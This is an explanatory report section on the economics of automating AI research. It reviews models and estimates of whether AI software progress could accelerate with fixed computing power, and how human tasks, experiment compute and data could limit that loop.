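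### How much automation explosive growth would take

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a condition for explosive growth that allows for automation in both research and the rest of the economy. Their full model has several research sectors that make one another more productive. With only one sector and λ at one, the condition is:

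γ + f_A(1−γ) > β(1−α)(1−f_Y)

Capital, such as laboratory equipment and computers, already does a share γ of research. Machines take over a share f_A of the research that people did, so the left side is capital's total share in research after automation. On the right, 1−α is the labour share in producing goods and services, and f_Y is the share of that labour that machines replace. Automating goods production makes the condition easier to meet because output then depends less on the number of workers, so better technology brings in more machines.

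If β = 3.1, the labour share is 0.6 and γ = 0.1, then with no further automation the left side is 0.1 and the right side is 3.1 × 0.6, or 1.86. Fully automating research raises the left side to 1, which is still below 1.86. Growth becomes explosive only if machines also take over about 46 per cent of the work people do in producing goods and services, with each task weighted by its share of pay.

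| Share of human research that machines take over | Share of human goods production they must also take over |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| 25% | 83% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 75% | 58% |
| All | 46% |

Each row in the table marks the point where growth stops slowing down and starts to accelerate. Just beyond that point the acceleration would be very gradual, so growth that is "explosive" in the mathematical sense can look quite ordinary for a long time. If machines did all the research and half of goods production, for example, a doubling of technology would raise its growth rate by about 18 per cent. Starting from growth of 1.3 per cent a year, that doubling would take roughly half a century, and the equations would not reach infinity for more than 300 years. These times leave out the initial burst from extra research effort, which would shorten them.

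If λ is below one, it multiplies the left side of the condition, so the result depends on the ratio r. The condition also assumes that r is the same for machine researchers as for human researchers.

### Whether AI makes ideas easier to find

The best-measured reason to expect a lower β with machines is that copies of an AI model don't vary in ability, so adding more of them doesn't lower the average. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49 per cent between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to college. Part of their evidence is that people who leave research for other work earn less than those who stay, which suggests that people on the margin between research and other work are less able researchers than average.

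Correcting for the decline in ability nearly doubles predicted long-run growth in Ekerdt and Wu's calculation. Trammell and Korinek translate this result into an r of about three fifths, or a β of about 1.67 if λ is one. At almost exactly that β, full automation of research would be enough without any automation of goods production, since 1.67 × 0.6 is 1. But the size of the correction is uncertain. A 49 per cent fall in ability over 57 years is about 1.2 per cent a year. Subtracting that from the 5.1 per cent yearly fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured since 1930 would lower β only to about 2.4, and machines would still have to take over about 31 per cent of goods production.

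Machines might also be less limited by the growing amount that researchers have to learn, which economists call the burden of knowledge. Agrawal and colleagues include this burden in a model of research as a search for useful combinations of existing ideas. Each researcher can draw on A^a pieces of knowledge out of a total of A, where the access parameter a is between zero and one. If a is one half and total knowledge grows from 100 pieces to 10,000, the number a researcher can draw on grows only from 10 to 100, so the share falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent.

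The number of possible combinations grows from about a thousand with 10 pieces of knowledge to about 10^30 with 100. Most of these are useless, and people have already found many of the useful ones. If discoveries rise only with the logarithm of the number of combinations, the model reduces to the standard idea production function with β equal to 1−a. An AI system that raised a from 0.5 to 0.8, for instance by finding the relevant papers in a literature that grows by 8 or 9 per cent a year, would lower β from 0.5 to 0.2.

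This gives a precise reason why AI could change β, and it limits how large the change could be. Since a is between zero and one, poor access to knowledge can't by itself produce a β above one. If the economy-wide figure of 3.1 is right, something else accounts for most of it. If the other obstacles multiply with this one, perfect access to everything ever discovered would still leave β above 2.1.

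The most likely explanation for the rest is that easier discoveries are being used up, which growth economists call fishing out. Aghion and colleagues expect this to hold back AI as well. The explanations overlap, so it is hard to say how much of β each accounts for. In a supplement to their paper, Ekerdt and Wu show that inventors who first patented in the 2010s received over 40 per cent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the age of the patents. They present this as a sign of declining ability but acknowledge that a growing burden of knowledge could explain part of it. Lowering β once for ability and again for the burden of knowledge might therefore count the same advantage of AI twice.

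Not everyone accepts that fishing out is happening. Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, report estimates by Klüppel and Knott that correspond to a β between −0.02 and −0.24, which would mean that ideas are not getting harder to find. That would favour the loop, but Klüppel and Knott also put λ at about −0.1, which taken literally means that more research effort slightly reduces discovery. They suspect that the cause is badly organised research, including too much outsourcing to universities. If they are right, adding AI researchers to the same organisations would achieve very little. Almeida and colleagues simulate AI in three roles: making researchers more effective, increasing their effective number, and helping them build on past ideas. They find explosive growth only for unusual combinations of parameter values.

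### Whether copies repeat each other's work

λ could move in either direction. Trammell and Korinek give a reason for it to rise, which is that human research can grow only by adding separate brains that communicate slowly. Additional computing power can go into a larger AI system instead of a larger number of them. A single system that holds a whole field in memory might avoid much of the duplication between rival teams, as well as the delay while one team waits to read another's results. It might also consider combinations of ideas too large for any person to keep in mind.

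On the other hand, a thousand copies of one model may all try the same thing first. Even models from different companies resemble each other. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites measurements on frontier models from four providers. Their errors in chemistry and physics had pairwise correlations above 0.8, apparently because the models had learned from much the same data. With a correlation of 0.8, averaging the answers of any number of models is no more accurate than averaging 1.25 independent answers. A laboratory that used AI systems to check each other's conclusions would therefore gain much less from adding systems than if their errors were independent.

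Research involves more than averaging opinions, however, and whoever runs the copies can give each one a different problem. Duplication is more worrying when the copies have to think of the problems themselves. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes a comparison of human and AI essays in which each extra AI essay added fewer new ideas than each extra human one, and the gap widened as the collection grew. A low λ would produce this pattern. But writing essays is very different from research, where experiments regularly give results that no model predicted and so push even identical copies in new directions.

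Evidence on whether AI narrows the range of scientific research is mixed. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reviews a study by Hao and colleagues of natural-science papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.63 per cent. The narrowing is small next to the difference in output, though those who took up AI may have been more productive to begin with. By contrast, Hill and Stein found that after the release of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown increased relative to research on those with known structures. AlphaFold2 made neglected proteins easier to study, whereas a general tool may draw researchers towards subjects with plenty of data, where it already works well.

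Competition could reduce the value of extra research even if no two firms did the same work. In Bazzichi and colleagues' model, firms choose between combining closely related ideas, which usually works but adds little, and combining distant ones, which often fails but adds a lot when it succeeds. AI helps most with distant combinations, but it also helps competitors, so each innovation earns profits for a shorter time. Under some conditions, firms attempt more distant combinations in the first stages of automation, then return to closely related ones as automation goes further. Knowledge can still grow faster because innovations come more often, but in some of the simulations each adds so much less that growth slows. This would look like a low λ in the idea production function, since each success adds less when all firms increase their research effort at once. The result is theoretical, and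 Bazzichi and colleagues don't estimate how close any real industry is to the point where firms return to closely related ideas.

### What a fixed β leaves out

A model with a fixed β already accounts for AI using up the easy discoveries sooner, so faster depletion alone does not worsen diminishing returns. Difficulty in the model depends on how far technology has advanced, whatever the date. If AI produces fifty years of progress in five, it also adds fifty years' worth of difficulty. β would rise only if AI used up one kind of discovery and left another. Bazzichi and colleagues cite evidence from drug development that AI helps most with moderately novel drugs. If AI quickly exhausted the problems that suit it, the remaining ones would be harder for AI than the historical record suggests.

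The fixed-β model also correctly allows a loop to accelerate despite diminishing returns, as it did in Kremer's account of early population growth. But it applies the returns measured for human research to machines as well. The table shows how much this could matter, assuming that machines do all the research and the labour share stays at 0.6.

| Assumption about research by machines | β | λ | Share of human goods production machines must also take over |
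|---|---|---|---|
| Same returns as human research | 3.1 | 1 | 46% |
| Twice as many copies raise discovery by only 41% | 3.1 | 0.5 | 73% |
| Perfect access to existing knowledge | 2.1 | 1 | 21% |
| No decline in ability, applied to the series since 1930 | 2.4 | 1 | 31% |
| No decline in ability, on Ekerdt and Wu's estimate | 1.67 | 1 | about none |

Even this range assumes that β and λ stay constant as AI improves, but they may not. Bazzichi and colleagues describe models by Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI favours work within well-understood fields and raises growth when ideas are getting harder to find. Only more capable AI leads scientists to explore new fields, which can slow growth because it spreads knowledge more thinly. If these models are right, data from the first years of AI-assisted research would give the wrong β for later years.

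## Whether AI software research can accelerate with fixed computing power

Automating all research would not be enough to cause explosive growth in the whole economy if machines faced the same returns as human researchers. Research on AI software could behave differently, because a company can run a better algorithm on chips it already owns. The improvement can let it run more AI researchers without anybody building a factory or selling more goods. This is the fastest version of the technological loop, and the only one in which computing power can stay fixed.

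### When growth speeds up

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the number of AI researchers of a given ability that a company can run on a fixed stock of chips. If A doubles, the same chips run twice as many. Suppose AI does all the research, and write C for the fixed amount of computing power. Research effort is then C · A, and the idea production function becomes:

growth rate of A = v · (C · A)^λ · A^(−β)

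Since v and C are constant, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is greater than one.

Each doubling of cumulative research effort gives the company more than enough AI researchers for the next doubling if r is above one, and too few if r is below one.

How quickly growth speeds up or slows down also depends on λ. With λ = 0.6 and r = 1.2, β is 0.5, and each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 7 per cent. With r = 0.8, β is 0.75, and each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 10 per cent. The table assumes the first doubling takes three months.

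| r | Second doubling takes | Eleventh doubling takes | First ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.3 months | 8.5 months | 50 months |
| 1.0 | 3.0 months | 3.0 months | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 2.8 months | 1.5 months | 22 months |

Early on, the three cases would be hard to tell apart. Even in the fading case, software becomes about a thousand times as efficient in a little over four years. In the accelerating case, the doublings get shorter so quickly that the equation reaches infinity after about 45 months. Real efficiency can't become infinite, so something the equation leaves out must slow the growth before then.

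### How large the jump could be

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, assume that AI research is fully automated and argue that r could well be above one, in which case AI progress would accelerate without new chips. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate how fast progress would become and how far it would go before fading.

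Their scenario begins when an AI company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. That is 900 times as much research labour, but they expect software to progress only about 15 times as fast. Their model gives labour and computing power for experiments a weight of one half each, so thinking 30 times as fast speeds up progress by a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers helps less, because they partly duplicate each other's work. With λ at 0.6, it speeds up progress by a further factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8.

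Davidson and Houlden compare this with a survey of five AI researchers. The researchers' answers about the total effect implied that software progress would be about 10 times as fast, but their separate answers about each source of improvement implied 28 times. Davidson and Houlden settle on a cautious median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because earlier AI systems would already have made some of the easiest improvements.

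They use a median of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They also assume that software has a ceiling and r falls steadily to zero as software approaches it. To place the ceiling, they compare AI training with human learning. A person's first 30 years of learning take perhaps 10^24 calculations, and they suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28. Matching human efficiency would therefore allow about a ten-thousandfold improvement. Better data and learning methods than the brain's could allow far more, since people learn from relatively little material and spend much of their time on things unrelated to their work. They estimate the total room for improvement at 6 to 16 factors of ten, and say this involves a fair amount of guesswork.

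They then ran many simulations with values drawn from these ranges and reported how often AI made what would be several years of progress at the recent pace in a much shorter time.

| Amount of AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

These are years of total progress, which recently came about equally from software and from additional computing power. Making three years of total progress through software alone therefore takes as much software progress as would normally occur in six years. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2, a language model that wrote passable paragraphs, from the first version of ChatGPT.

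Most of the jump in the typical case comes from the initial speed-up. In Davidson and Houlden's equations, with every input at its median, software initially doubles about every 11 days instead of every three months, which is about eight times as fast. The pace rises by only about 17 per cent over the first seven or eight doublings, then r drops below one and progress slows. By the end of the first year, software has doubled about 26 times, and progress is little more than twice its old pace. At a steady eight times the old pace, software would have doubled 32 times.

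The loop still makes a large difference because it keeps the initial speed from fading quickly. If the company received the same initial boost but its AI researchers then stopped improving, software would double only about 11 times in that year, even without a ceiling. Much more dramatic outcomes need both a high r and a distant ceiling. Erdil and Barnett, whom Davidson and Houlden cite as sceptics, doubt that the acceleration would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

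The simulations assume that capability keeps improving with each doubling of software as it has in recent years, and that nobody slows the work to check that new systems are safe. On the other hand, they hold computing power fixed, although companies would probably still be adding chips.

### Where the estimates of r come from

Davidson and Houlden based their median of 1.2 on an estimate from computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. Researchers at Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the training efficiency of vision models doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research input. Davidson and Houlden then made five adjustments to this figure.

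| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Measured training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Researchers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers have no new scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software gets closer to its ceiling | 1.2 |

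The second row depends on how many extra copies of an AI system would be as useful as a more capable one. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that doubling training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, while studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden use 2. Using 1.7 throughout would lower the final r to about 1.0, and using 2.5 would raise it to 1.5, so this choice can determine whether their typical case accelerates.

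Their odds of acceleration, about 60 per cent, also follow from the range they chose for r. They give equal weight to equal percentage changes between 0.4 and 3.6, which puts 58 per cent of the distribution above one. The simulation therefore adds no evidence about these odds beyond their own judgement about the adjustments.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, try two other methods. One measures research effort by the number of published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. The central estimates of r are above one in all three fields and highest for language models, but they are very uncertain.

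The other method uses data from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, for 2022 to 2025. Its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year, and its staff about 2.3-fold. Ho and Whitfill give computing power a weight of about two thirds, based on its share of research spending. They take the efficiency of language-model training to have grown threefold a year. Since r is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of effort, their figures, in continuously compounded rates, give:

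r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 1.1 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.96

This estimate describes a period when both labour and computing power were growing. If computing power stays fixed, AI can increase only the labour part of research effort. Ho and Whitfill give labour a weight of one third and calculate that r therefore has to fall by a factor of three, which puts all their estimates below one. The OpenAI figure drops to about 0.3. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 already includes a similar reduction, which is smaller because they give labour a weight of one half.

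| Source | Measure of research effort | r before the deduction | r with fixed computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, three fields | Published papers | Above 1 in each | Below 1 in each |
| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI | Staff and computing power | 0.96 | 0.3 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Research input in computer vision, with adjustments | 2.4 | 1.2 |

How much fixed computing power slows research depends on how well extra researchers can make up for a lack of experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) fitted two models to data from four AI companies. The results from one suggested that labour and computing power can replace each other fairly easily, and the results from the other suggested that they cannot.

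A more recent estimate considers only the computing power that runs the AI researchers, not what their experiments need. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the returns on efficiency at 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and adds a separate condition on how quickly AI learns to do new research tasks. The central estimate is barely above the threshold even before any deduction for experiments, and the interval extends far above and below the threshold.

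### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement is about how fast software is improving. If research effort grew as quickly as in Ho and Whitfill's OpenAI calculation, software efficiency would have to grow by a factor of about 3.2 a year for r to equal one. They use a factor of three, so a small error could move their estimate of r above one.

Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate that the training efficiency of language models doubles every eight or nine months, or grows 2.5-fold to 2.8-fold a year. Adding improvements made after the main training run shortens their doubling time to six months, or fourfold growth a year. Assuming the same growth in effort for both, the slower estimate gives an r between 0.8 and 0.9, and the faster one gives 1.2. Tadepalli finds that published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of about ten. Knowing the true rate would remove 45 per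 cent of his uncertainty about whether a software-driven acceleration happens, more than knowing all his other inputs combined.

Estimates can differ widely even for a single task. Epoch AI found that the efficiency of image recognition doubled every nine months, whereas OpenAI found that it doubled every 16. Davidson and Houlden attribute part of the gap to OpenAI's method, which tracked the computing power needed to reach one fixed level of performance. This leaves out gains from algorithms that help only at larger scales. Researchers can keep finding such algorithms when they get more hardware every year, but a company with a fixed stock of chips would run out of new ones to find. The slower figure is therefore probably more relevant to a research loop with fixed computing power.

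Frequent measurements would help to separate these effects, but Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* says such data are rare in software research. For language models, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate, so they had to assume that software improved at a constant pace. They note that progress may have accelerated with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

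Research effort is also hard to measure. Counting papers on language misses the work of engineers who publish nothing and ideas from other fields. For example, the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses a type of connection between layers that researchers had developed for computer vision. Counting a company's staff and chips misses what the company learns from universities.

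Including academic research would probably raise r, because it has grown more slowly than the AI companies have. This would lower the estimated growth of effort without changing the growth of efficiency. If total effort had grown at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year instead of 1.15, Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r would rise from 0.96 to about 1.4. But discoveries made outside the large companies may contribute less, because nobody knows whether they will work at the largest scale.

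Ho and Whitfill also doubt that better statistics would be enough, because research effort could grow far faster in an automated laboratory than in the economies the idea production function was meant to describe. The function sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, so with enough researchers it predicts almost any amount of progress in five minutes. In reality, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

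The equation also counts copies of AI researchers without accounting for their intelligence, yet even an unlimited number of copies of GPT-2 would be of little use in a laboratory. If greater intelligence helps research much more than greater numbers do, r could be higher than the estimates suggest. But r could be lower if the output is measured as intelligence, which has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency.

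Ho and Whitfill conclude that experiments are now the best way to make progress on whether AI software research can accelerate with fixed computing power. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each team improves the software. If teams with small budgets did nearly as well as those with large ones, fixed computing power would be a weaker constraint. Other experiments could test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones, and how much of past progress came from better data instead of better algorithms.

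Experiments probably won't fully settle whether AI software research can accelerate with fixed computing power. Testing an algorithm at the largest scale takes as much computing power as training a leading model, which only a few organizations can afford. A randomized trial would also measure human researchers, or present AI systems, under today's conditions. It could considerably narrow the range of estimates for the effect of computing power, but it could not show how quickly ideas will get harder to find after software has improved a thousandfold.

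### Before research is fully automated

The condition r > 1 applies once AI does all the research. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a condition that also covers laboratories where people still do much of the work. He defines a recursive reproduction number:

R_AI = χ · a ÷ σ

Here *a* measures how much a small improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that gain that remains after testing, training and deployment, and σ measures how quickly further progress gets harder. If R_AI is above one, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles. If it is below one, the effect dies away, as the chain reaction does in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor.

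With full automation, no delay and no losses, a equals λ and σ equals β, so R_AI is the same as r. In practice, a low χ can prevent an organization's research from accelerating even when its AI is good enough to cause acceleration. If a ÷ σ is 1.5 but only 60 per cent of the gain reaches the next model, R_AI is 0.9. People can remain involved without lowering χ much if they check and adopt the AI's contributions efficiently.

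In Burtsev's simplest model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress but leaves R_AI unchanged. A laboratory can therefore improve its models fast without being in a self-amplifying loop. It can also enter such a loop before anybody notices, because the acceleration is very slow when R_AI is just above one. Benchmark scores can rise steeply with or without such a loop.

Burtsev also shows that competing laboratories can form a loop together even if none of them could alone. Suppose that an improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.8 times as much further improvement at the same laboratory, and 0.3 times as much at the other through publications, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Each laboratory alone is below the threshold of 1, but the reproduction number for the pair is 1.1. Someone who estimates r for a single company could miss this loop.

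Burtsev doesn't estimate R_AI for any real laboratory. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) attempts a rough calculation with a closely related condition, using Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. Each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by 15 per cent for progress to accelerate by itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would therefore have to become 15 per cent more productive by moving from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. Even if AI had made research four times as productive over the previous two years, which is very likely an overestimate, the gain would be only 9 per cent per point. This suggests that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, although the gain per point could rise as AI takes over more of the work.

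### How fast the loop can turn

An AI model cannot help with research until it has finished training and testing, and this delay limits how fast the loop can run. In Burtsev's mathematical model, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most a factor of R_AI per development cycle, however productive research becomes. If R_AI is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, the effect takes almost two years to double. Shorter cycles would make the effect grow faster, but more research within each cycle would not raise growth above that limit.

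Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, reaches the stronger conclusion that an equation for growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time, which is the time needed to go once around the loop, shrinks towards zero. If every generation takes a year, only ten generations fit into ten years. Each may improve on the last by a larger factor than before, but capability is still finite after ten years. If the generation time instead starts at one year and halves with every step, infinitely many generations fit into two years.

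Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. His simplest example is dA/dt = A · log(A), in which the logarithm of A doubles at regular intervals. If A starts at 10, it reaches 100 after one interval, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three. The standard equation for software research cannot produce this pattern, because it allows only steady or slowing growth when r is at most one, and growth to infinity in finite time when r is above one. Accelerating growth could therefore transform AI within a few years without being explosive in the mathematical sense.

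Davidson and Houlden include the delay in a variant of their model. Each time the pace of progress doubles, the company has to halve its training time, which uses up some of its software improvements. The results hardly change. But this variant assumes that training can keep getting shorter, and Ord expects faster-than-exponential growth to end when the generation time can't shrink any further. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, software doubles every 11 days from the start. To keep up that pace, a company would have to train and test new models within days, or get most of its improvements from changes that don't require a new training run.

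## How human work, computing power and data can limit the loop

Laboratories will probably automate their research gradually, with people doing whatever AI cannot do yet. AI research also needs things that better software does not supply directly, such as chips for experiments and data for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists five possible bottlenecks: human labour, data, computing power for running AI researchers, computing power for experiments, and computing power for training new models. A shortage of any of these resources matters more if the resource is hard to replace with something else.

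### When AI can do only some of the tasks

Suppose AI can do half the tasks in research, such as writing code, while only people can do the other half, such as deciding which experiments to run. If a laboratory adds AI systems but no people, finished code piles up until somebody decides what to do with it. When the elasticity of substitution between tasks, θ, is below one, the tasks are complements, and those that AI has not taken over eventually limit the pace of research.

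Write f for the share of tasks AI can do, L for human labour and C for AI labour. (The equation for software research wrote AI labour as C · A.) Once AI labour is plentiful enough for people to leave it all the tasks it can do, research effort is:

R = [f^(1/θ) · C^((θ−1)/θ) + (1−f)^(1/θ) · L^((θ−1)/θ)]^(θ/(θ−1))

Let η be the percentage rise in research effort from 1 per cent more AI labour. It equals the AI term's share of the sum in the brackets:

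η = 1/(1 + x^(1/θ) · (C/L)^((1−θ)/θ))

Here x is (1−f)/f, the ratio of tasks that only people can do to tasks that AI can do. The table shows what happens when θ is 0.5 and AI can do half the tasks, so x is 1.

| AI labour per unit of human labour (C/L) | η | Research effort compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 times |
| 10 | 0.09 | 3.64 times |
| 100 | 0.01 | 3.96 times |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4 times |

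A hundredfold increase in AI labour doesn't quite double research effort. Teaching AI to do more of the tasks can increase it far more. With unlimited AI labour, research effort reaches a ceiling of L ÷ (1−f)^(1/(1−θ)). At the same θ, that ceiling rises from 4 times the human-only level to 100 times if AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, and to 10,000 times if it can do 99 per cent.

The usual reply to the bottleneck argument is therefore that x will fall. To hold η constant, x has to fall in proportion to (C/L)^(−(1−θ)). If C/L doubles every year and θ is 0.5, x must fall by about 29 per cent a year. If AI could do half the tasks at the start, it would have to be able to do about 59 per cent after one year, 85 per cent after five and 97 per cent after ten. Research effort would then eventually grow as fast as AI labour. If x fell by only 10 per cent a year, research effort could not grow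 by more than about 23 per cent a year in the long run, however fast AI labour grew.

Davidson and colleagues likewise find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. But the faster the loop runs, the faster automation must advance. If AI labour grew tenfold in a year, x would have to fall by 68 per cent in that year.

### Weak links in past automation

Economists call such tasks weak links, since a chain is only as strong as its weakest one. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed. In an essay quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Charles Jones points out that desktop computers are now about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but the people using them are not 100 million times as productive.

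Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, applies the same reasoning to research. Computers invert matrices very fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He concludes that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, estimates the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much research results improve as AI becomes more capable. He links these returns to the opportunities in each field, so a rise in benchmark scores could matter a lot in one science and little in another.

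Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, look for weak links in the history of American business. They combine official industry data with answers from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool about which tasks firms automated in which years, a step they call "heroic". They find that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. A firm switches to a machine when it costs the same as a worker, so automating a task brings no gain at first, only later as the machine keeps improving.

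They then calculate that about 87 per cent of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines went on improving at the tasks they already did. Both sides can use this result, because it confirms that better machines achieve little when the set of automated tasks is fixed, but also indicates that most of the growth that did occur came from automating more tasks.

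Jones and Tonetti simulate a future economy in which automation produces more ideas and those ideas lead to more automation. If automation continues as it has in private business, growth rises to only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only once the last weak links are gone. They call these numbers preliminary.

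Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to this emphasis on weak links. But people can accept that weak links matter and still expect fast growth. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. Bayesian Investor predicts at least 30 per cent, expecting automation to come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume.

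Jones and Tonetti assume that θ is below one, and they cite the economist Alwyn Young's estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour. That estimate is for the production of goods and services. Nobody has measured θ between human and AI researchers.

### How fast AI is learning research tasks

Tadepalli tries to measure how fast AI research is being automated. His model separates capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) from efficiency (how much work a unit of computing power does on those tasks). The standard idea production function merges the two, so it treats enough weak researchers as equal to one brilliant researcher.

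In this model, with human labour and chips fixed, progress accelerates only if both capability and efficiency improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI needs very little computing power for the tasks it can do, but the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress. The laboratory has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks if only capability improves.

Tadepalli measures capability using time horizons from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon of the leading models has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none longer.

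He then estimates how much of researchers' working time goes into tasks of each length. He uses 96 METR tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, and fits a curve to those that took more than four hours. Along this curve, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before.

Some of the growth in time horizons came from additional computing power for training, so Tadepalli counts only the 46 per cent that he attributes to software. He sets θ at 0.61 and takes the growth of research effort from the growth of AI companies' staff. In continuously compounded yearly rates, the returns on capability are:

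(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) ÷ ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

Tadepalli estimates the slope of the curve at 1.31, the growth of the time horizon at 1.93 and the growth of research effort at 0.86. Without rounding, he gets 3.45, well above the threshold of one. The numerator implies that the share of work only people can do shrinks by about 69 per cent a year. On his other estimates, a fall of about 30 per cent would be enough to keep up with the growth in efficiency.

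This margin depends on little data. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours, so the curve for longer projects is an extrapolation. Fitting the curve to all tasks above one hour instead would lower the returns on capability to about 1.4. Setting θ to zero, so that no task can make up for another, would lower them by about as much. Both changes together would lower them to about 0.5.

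Ranking tasks by length alone may be a bigger problem. An experienced researcher can decide which of ten experiments to run in five minutes, but that decision may be harder for AI than a week of programming. METR also says that its tasks differ from real work because they are scored automatically, have a clear scope and need little outside context. If the last human tasks in research are short judgements that no benchmark covers, time horizons could keep doubling without those judgements getting any closer to being automated.

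The returns on efficiency, 1.07, are efficiency growth of 0.92 divided by the same 0.86. Half the weight in the 0.92 is on the falling cost of running AI models at a fixed level of performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of that fall to distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. If so, the savings partly depend on a supply of better large models to imitate, which have so far taken more computing power to train.

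Tadepalli drew random values for all six inputs 200,000 times. Capability was sufficient in 85 per cent of the draws, efficiency in 56 per cent, and both in 49 per cent. He warns against reading 49 per cent as the probability of an acceleration, because he chose the ranges to span published evidence that is noisy and describes past AI development. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80 per cent of the draws, which he considers a more robust result. It means that human bottlenecks may be less of an obstacle than the slow growth of AI labour on fixed chips.

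The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. It also leaves out AI with far better research judgement than any person, except as an efficiency gain on tasks the AI already does.

### Computing power for experiments

A laboratory with a million AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. More thinking might make up for limited computing power if the researchers designed better experiments and discarded bad ideas before testing them. Whitfill and Wu used the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can substitute for computing power, but their two estimates conflict.

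Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. In Whitfill and Wu's main model, computing power per employee rose 2.58 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of computing power. That gives a θ of 2.58, which means labour and computing power can easily replace each other. If θ and r are both above one, fixed computing power for experiments would not stop an acceleration.

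Their other model counts experiments nearly as large as a company's largest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that an experiment of this size became more expensive relative to the cost of a researcher, even though each calculation became cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing power, which would make sense if researchers could not do without large experiments. The model's estimate of θ is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If θ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments also rises. Software progress could then accelerate with a fixed supply of chips only if β were below zero, in which case it would accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers.

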